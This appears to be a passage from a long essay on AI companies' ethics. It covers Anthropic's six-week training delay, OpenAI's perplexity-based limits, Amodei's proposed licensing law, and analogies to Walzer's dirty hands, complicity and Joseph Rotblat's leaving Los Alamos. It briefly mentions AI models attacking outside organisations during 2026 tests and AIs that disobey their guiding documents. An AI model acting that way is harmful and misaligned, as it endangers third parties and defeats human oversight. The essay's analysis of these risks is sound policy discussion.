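Amodei called six weeks substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay uses up nearly half that lead. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still advance about 77 per cent further in a year than at its old pace.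 Anthropic's delay affects only the first stage of training one model, so other work can continue.

The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than Amodei expected. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay made a disaster or a government crackdown less likely, or they may have bought the shares for unrelated reasons. If investors do reward delays, other companies will have a much stronger reason to delay than recruiting alone provides, but one day's trading in a newly listed company isn't enough to tell.

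### How OpenAI responded

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and wanted companies to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. It did not announce a matching delay. It said its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

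OpenAI had prepared much of the proposal before Anthropic announced anything. On 22 November Pachocki had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on a collection of OpenAI's internal code. If the company uses natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 40 per cent. Pachocki expected new and unpredictable abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be about 50 per cent.

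He wanted companies to agree on a limit and not cross it until they could monitor their models better. Scores from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the text used in the test. They also miss improvements that companies make after a model's initial training. Even so, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI revealed commercially sensitive information about its progress, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had.

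The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay in support of shared safeguards. Amodei then welcomed the perplexity measure in his November essay. By then each company was building on the other's proposals, which is close to what Amodei means by a race to the top. Both companies had given up some secrecy through these proposals, but neither company had yet persuaded the other to stop training at the same time.

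#### Agreement or law

The two companies disagree about who should enforce the limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI wants companies to agree on standards but hasn't specified where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to violators. Amodei wants legislation, because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

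His proposed law has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier AI company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve future ones.
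- Companies could not train or release models above certain levels of ability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and he does not think following the rules should by itself protect companies from lawsuits.

The proposal is demanding. Anthropic's voluntary version is much weaker, with a 14-day wait that is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. He could reasonably reply that a company that waited 90 days by itself would fall behind rivals that didn't wait at all. If that is right, voluntary example can move the industry only part of the way to the standard he thinks it needs.

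### Whether restraint cost OpenAI customers

Rivals' behaviour will depend partly on what happens to companies that slow down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's forecast for the quarter.

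OpenAI's revenue stopped growing around the time of the September pause, but people familiar with its business mainly blamed a disappointing response to GPT-6.2. The pause and the cancelled release might have contributed by leaving OpenAI without a better model to sell. The report doesn't establish that, or show that the customers OpenAI failed to win went to Google or Anthropic. Annualised revenue is also a company's own projection from recent sales, not a measure of market share. Executives at other companies could easily conclude from the same figures that caution is expensive, even if it had little to do with OpenAI's trouble.

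### The critics' case

Thezvi argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to build more capable models as well as safer ones, and that the extra safety only partly makes up for the extra danger. OpenAI's recent history gives this argument some support. It spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and business tools, and this competition led both companies to invest heavily in chips and cut some prices.

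Anthropic's defenders reply that the other companies were already racing. They can point to Google's autumn releases, which came quickly even though Google wasn't clearly responding to Anthropic alone. But OpenAI would probably have worked less urgently on coding tools if its main rival had been losing.

The critics also think the standard is too low. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate for building AI more capable than people. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of extremely capable AI. The institute considers such AI very dangerous, so a more optimistic panel would probably have given higher grades. But Amodei himself now asks for a law much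 stricter than his company's practices, so it is hard to argue that copying those practices would be enough.

A defender can answer that standards have risen. In 2023 companies competed to publish safety policies, and by 2026 they were admitting outside evaluators and publishing data about their training. Anthropic's example also helped to shape California's law on frontier AI, which requires the largest developers to publish policies like those Anthropic had introduced voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the legislature passed it. The requirement also covers companies that had no interest in appealing to the people Anthropic recruits.

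Companies can also lower their standards. By early 2026 Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, which left its competitors with a weaker example to match. The law doesn't prevent this, because companies write their own policies. Thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California separate from its main safety policy. He thinks this shows that a company can satisfy a reporting rule without letting it influence its real decisions.

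Karpf distrusts the arrangement because the company that wants to set the pace is ahead of its competitors and has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would protect Anthropic from newer competitors. That is a good reason to examine the rules Anthropic proposes, but it is a weaker objection to a delay that only Anthropic has promised, because its rivals can use the time to catch up.

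#### Leading from behind

The most practical disagreement is over whether a company has to be at the front to have influence. Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leader, but he adds in a footnote that it also works to some extent for other companies. Volvo's seat belt design spread even though Volvo was never the world's largest carmaker. METR has never trained a frontier model, yet it helped to invent the safety policies that AI companies adopted. OpenAI published its perplexity scores while it was behind Anthropic in business sales.

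Defenders reply that these examples needed help from leading companies. ARC Evals could describe a safety policy, but it needed a company with dangerous models to try one out. An outside evaluator can't examine a model unless its developer allows it, and the best researchers may not apply to a company whose models are a year out of date. These are good arguments against falling far behind, but they don't show that Anthropic needs to be first, or even level with OpenAI. Researchers and legislators would probably still listen to a company whose models were a few months behind.

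A company could test this by giving up part of its lead and watching whether its influence fell. Anthropic's delay is a small version of that test, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the company's safety work isn't ready by January. If OpenAI or Google then postponed one of its own training runs without an incident prompting it, that would be stronger evidence of a race to the top than anything either company did in 2026.

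## What a company that goes ahead would owe

Suppose a company's rivals would build a dangerous technology anyway, they are more careless than the company, and its taking part lowers the total risk. As with Captain Responsible, Wisor would let the company go ahead but still call its conduct objectionable, because the reasons against endangering people are outweighed but still apply. The company therefore has duties that an ordinary business doesn't.

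Wisor gives no formula for how much a company must do to meet each duty. He thinks it depends partly on how much the company gains, and on whether it is trying to keep a worse rival out or merely using the rival as an excuse. Outsiders can check what the company does about each duty, though they can't see its motives.

### Four duties and how to check them

Wisor thinks George could keep his integrity in the weapons laboratory if he took the job reluctantly, worked slowly and supported efforts to ban the weapons. He would lose it if he chased promotions and then moved to an even worse laboratory. Wisor wants institutions to have a public procedure for identifying their most objectionable activities and explaining how they will reform them or make up for them. An outsider could ask a company to list the times it considered the worse-actor argument, including the times it still held back. If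 it has never held back, it is probably using the argument as an excuse.

Anthropic would have an entry for each side of the list, because it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in two ways in the same week that it dropped its pledge to pause. These decisions may be consistent, since Anthropic could believe that leaving the race would do much more harm than losing a contract. A company following Wisor's procedure would have to explain the difference.

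The second duty is to say publicly that the act is bad and that a different situation would be better. George's friends can judge his later conduct against what he told them when he took the job. Anthropic does some of this in *Claude's Constitution*, where it writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. A good test is whether a company says this just as plainly to investors and large customers when it seeks their money.

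Wisor also expects the company to work for rules that would end the situation. He cites the philosophers Christopher Heath Wellman and Andrew Altman, who think a person who benefits from an unjust arrangement must do more to weaken it than to sustain it. DuPont failed this test for a decade, selling CFCs while leading the opposition to controls on them. Outsiders can assess an AI company by comparing what its lobbyists request in private with what its leaders say in essays, and by checking whether it supports a rule that would burden it more than its rivals. Some rules don't require a worldwide agreement. Wisor suggests that a country with large capital markets could impose conditions on foreign companies that want to list their shares there.

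Finally, the company must compensate the people it harms. The gas company owes compensation to all eight neighbours it injures each year, and it can't pay them less because its rivals would have injured 12 more people. It meets this duty if it pays before a court makes it. In AI, the duty could extend to the outside organisations that companies' models attacked during tests in 2026.

Wisor thinks a company that leaves for moral reasons may also owe some compensation if a worse company replaces it, because it already had a relationship with the people affected. A company that never entered owes them nothing. Companies therefore have a reason to think carefully before entering, since doing so may create obligations they can't escape by leaving. But it seems harsh to make the departing company pay for harm its successor chose to do, and Wisor assigns it only a smaller share.

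### Dirty hands

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) discusses politicians who do wrong in order to do right. One of his examples is a candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest party boss. Another is a newly elected leader who opposes torture but orders a captured rebel tortured to find out where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks an act like this can be exactly right by its results and still leave the person who did it guilty of a wrong, which he calls having dirty hands.

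Walzer's account adds guilt to Wisor's duties. Walzer wants the candidate with scruples to make the deal because that candidate knows it is wrong. The politician's willingness to admit his guilt and bear it is the only evidence the public has that he is good enough for the job, since a politician who cared only about politics would pretend he had done nothing wrong.

Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet", which falls short of admitting a wrong. Gambling with other people's lives without their permission wrongs them even if the gamble succeeds, whereas losing a fair bet is just bad luck. The company might reply that it has done nothing wrong because it has made everyone safer. It would then be rejecting the idea of dirty hands, and it shouldn't also ask for the sympathy that people give to a leader facing a terrible choice.

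Walzer's argument also fits politicians better than companies. He thinks politicians differ from other entrepreneurs because they claim to act in our name and their office makes them responsible for results. A company that says it is building AI for humanity makes a similar claim, but nobody elected it. Walzer adds that the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions where we might have to do terrible things. Anthropic's founders held no office that required them to start an AI company, so his dirty-hands argument is a poor reason to enter the race. It may be a better reason to continue, now that other people depend on what the company does.

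According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer applied the idea to a crooked construction deal in 1973 but later came to think that leaders could override deep moral limits only in conditions approaching catastrophe. Human extinction would certainly qualify, but an AI company would itself be adding to that danger, so it needs much better evidence than the politician does.

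In the 1973 article Walzer also considers Albert Camus's play about revolutionaries who kill and then accept execution. He prefers their approach to leaving the guilty person alone with his conscience, because it lets other people decide the punishment. If he is right, a company can't make amends by announcing how much its decision troubles it.

### Degrees of complicity

Walzer writes about the person who gives the order, while *On Complicity and Compromise*, by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013), is about people who contribute to a wrong that somebody else commits. A contributor's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters to it, and how freely and knowingly the contributor acts. Sharing the wrongdoer's aims increases the blame, but a person can be complicit without sharing them.

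One of Lepora and Goodin's cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. People who had organised the genocide controlled the camps and used the aid to strengthen their position. Doctors could not stay without indirectly helping these people, or leave without abandoning sick people who had killed nobody. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that November, while other sections stayed longer. Lepora and Goodin think a person can sometimes be right to accept complicity, although the complicity still counts against what she does.

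In Sudan, the government did the killing and the oil company Talisman helped to pay for it. In an AI company, blame for a reckless training run would fall mainly on the executives who approved it. An engineer who solved a problem that nobody else could solve would share more of the blame than a cook in the staff canteen. Cloud suppliers and investors would also share it, but they could reduce their part by attaching safety conditions to the chips and money they provide.

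A careful company can also be complicit in what its rivals do. If it publishes a method that makes their models more dangerous, or knowingly pushes them to release products early, it contributes to the harm those products cause. A company that compensates people only for injuries from its own products may therefore be leaving out much of its responsibility.

### Why Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project

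Permission to do something objectionable lasts only as long as the facts that justify it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised early in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said he agonised for months over whether to work on one. Germany's rapid conquest of Poland convinced him to do it, because he thought that if the Allies had a bomb, they could deter Hitler from using one. He said fear of the Germans was his only reason for taking part.

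Joseph Rotblat arrived in January 1944 at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. At a dinner that March, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat was shocked. He had also seen how much money and labour the Americans needed, and he doubted that Germany could match it during the war. Late in the year James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, told him that intelligence reports showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

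Historians disagree about some of this. Rotblat insisted that Chadwick told him in October, but OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, part of an American government history, gives the date as November. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of his account. *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, by his biographer Brown (2025), calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version, "but no less noble". Rotblat was also worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He may have had several reasons for leaving, but he left soon after learning that his stated reason for joining no longer applied.

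Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos in these circumstances, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*, although a few leading physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, had refused to join the bomb project. *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from an article Rotblat published in 1985, lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right before debating how to use the bomb. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

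This is one man's recollection, 40 years later, of people who had disagreed with him. The argument about Japan was also serious, but it was a new justification, since the scientists had feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Anyone who had joined only to deter Hitler needed to decide again whether to build a bomb for use against a country that had none. It was easier to keep working, and by then they were close to finding out whether the bomb would explode.

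### Saying in advance when to stop

A company that goes ahead because a rival would be worse should say, before starting, what would make it stop. The worse-actor argument depends on the rival being likely to act, so evidence that the rival is unlikely to act would be a reason to stop. When Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme, the likelihood of a German bomb fell almost to zero, and the argument failed however terrible such a bomb would have been. It can also fail if the rival becomes more careful or if the company's own work turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

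The gas company could promise to stop selling if its rivals' gas became as safe as its own. Closing would then cause no extra injuries, even if all its customers switched to the rivals. An independent inspector could measure the leaks each year and publish the results, and the company could set a date by which it would close if the inspector found that the rivals' gas was as safe. It would have to write down these commitments before building a bigger factory, because its managers would have much more to lose afterwards by admitting that the company was no longer needed.

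Anthropic's conditions for stopping, such as evidence that nobody can make very advanced AI safe, are sensible. But it has not said exactly what would satisfy them, and it would largely judge for itself whether they had been met. Precise conditions also have disadvantages, because nobody can foresee every danger, and a company might feel free to continue despite any danger the conditions don't mention.

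Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, declined to give a fixed threshold when an interviewer asked when the company should halt. Speaking only for himself, he said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, according to remarks a reader quoted in a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what stopping could accomplish. He might stop if an announcement would persuade governments or other companies to act, but not if they would laugh and carry on.

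His answer is reasonable for someone who judges by results. But it leaves the decision to people inside the company when they are under the most pressure to continue. Anthropic could at least take the clear case Karnofsky describes, publish it as a binding condition, and let outside evaluators decide whether the signs are there. For unclear cases, it could promise to show those evaluators its evidence and explain publicly why it chose to continue.

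Staff also need access to the evidence. Rotblat learned about the German programme only because Chadwick happened to tell him, and security officers then forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not prompt them to reconsider. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some departing employees had signed agreements not to criticise it, and said it would not enforce them. A company that takes stopping seriously should never ask for such agreements, because the people who resign may be the first to notice that its justification no longer holds.

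### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith reasoned about his own participation much as Rotblat had. He believes the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk of building it, because people know so little about how to make it safe. He thinks the only viable justification is that somebody else will build it anyway, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid any company, including Anthropic, from trying.

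He joined to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He admits that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey such documents, in which case better instructions won't help much. But he thinks that an AI could also do terrible harm by following badly chosen instructions, and that the document might limit how power-hungry people can use the model. His background suited him to the work, and he wanted to see how the safety plans he had written about would work in practice.

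He is gloomy about those plans, which he says amount to getting lucky or having AIs solve the safety problem for us, under intense commercial and political pressure. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and focus on advocacy and published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should behave as it would want every company to behave, which would mean not racing. He rejects this because some competitors' statements suggest they would race whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't influence them. That may be true of some companies. But the claim needs regular checking, because a competitor's public bravado one year may not predict how it would respond to an offer of a verifiable agreement the next.

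Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would consider it a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write publicly as much as he wanted. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably afford to leave. He did not specify what Anthropic would have to do to make him leave, but said he hoped to admit a mistake if he made one.

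### The case for leaving

People who think safety researchers should leave AI companies argue that an employee usually strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, which Carlsmith accepts as a starting point. If the organisation makes the world more dangerous, a talented recruit probably adds to the danger. Respected researchers also lend the company their reputations, and they become unavailable to governments and nonprofits that might restrain it. Some critics think work on restraining AI companies belongs outside them, because the companies have strong reasons to resist.

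Carlsmith replies that an AI company can do things outsiders can't, such as testing its own models and publishing evidence of danger. This argument is convincing for someone whose safety work would not otherwise happen, but much less so for someone who mainly makes the models more capable. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the second person also contributes more to any harm.

Readers also worried about financial incentives. One asked why someone who might have to judge whether further training was safe would accept shares that could lose much of their value if he decided it wasn't. An Anthropic employee answered that his shares influenced him very little compared with his friends and his secure, prestigious job, and that he had pledged half the shares to charity. Other readers replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and that pressure from colleagues added to the problem.

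An employee who pledges shares to charity still has a conflict of interest. Anthropic has matched some early employees' donations three to one, so $1 of pledged shares can provide $4 for charity. An employee who cares about those charities could have a stronger reason to want the share price to rise than one who planned to spend the money on luxuries. Carlsmith disclosed that he also wanted the money for himself and his family, which at least lets readers judge his bias for themselves.

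Leaving can do harm too. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post, urges the company's worried employees to resign and start a safer AI company, a plan it describes as completely new. The joke is that Anthropic's founders did this when they left OpenAI. A researcher who leaves to work for a regulator, or to explain the danger publicly as Coxon did, doesn't add another competitor, but Anthropic may still replace that person with someone less cautious. That risk matters more if the job is checking the company's safety tests than if it is one of hundreds of similar engineering jobs.

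### Which duties cost something

A company could claim to accept all of these duties while changing very little. The easiest one to fulfill is saying that its work is dangerous. One reader of Carlsmith's essay observed that many people think AI companies warn about extinction because it is good for business. They may be wrong about the motive, but a warning that could attract customers is weak evidence that a company has moral qualms about its work.

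A company risks little by supporting regulation if it expects the law to fail or to hurt its competitors more. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be expensive for Anthropic if it became law, but proposing it required little sacrifice. Spending money and calling in political favours to get it passed would be better evidence that Anthropic wants the law, especially if it kept supporting the bill after legislators removed the parts that would burden its rivals.

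One per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been $168 million, enough to start a compensation fund for people and organisations that AI systems harm. Only payments beyond what the law requires would be evidence of the company's sense of duty. An independent administrator would have to decide the claims, because otherwise the company could announce a generous fund and pay out very little.

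Stopping is the hardest obligation to meet. Carlsmith is wary of arguments for Anthropic that rely on it doing the right thing when this would cripple its business. Joseph Rotblat gave up his place on the Manhattan Project, the most important physics project of his time, and security officers wrongly suspected him of spying, but he could return to a laboratory in Liverpool that wanted him. A frontier AI company that stopped would have no comparable work to return to.

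A company can prepare so that stopping would be less ruinous, much as Carlsmith did with his own finances. It could keep enough cash to pay its staff through a long pause, negotiate the right to suspend its computing contracts, and develop sources of income that don't depend on training ever more capable models. Anthropic's long cloud computing contracts would make stopping more ruinous, so its accounts may be better evidence than its essays of whether it could stop.
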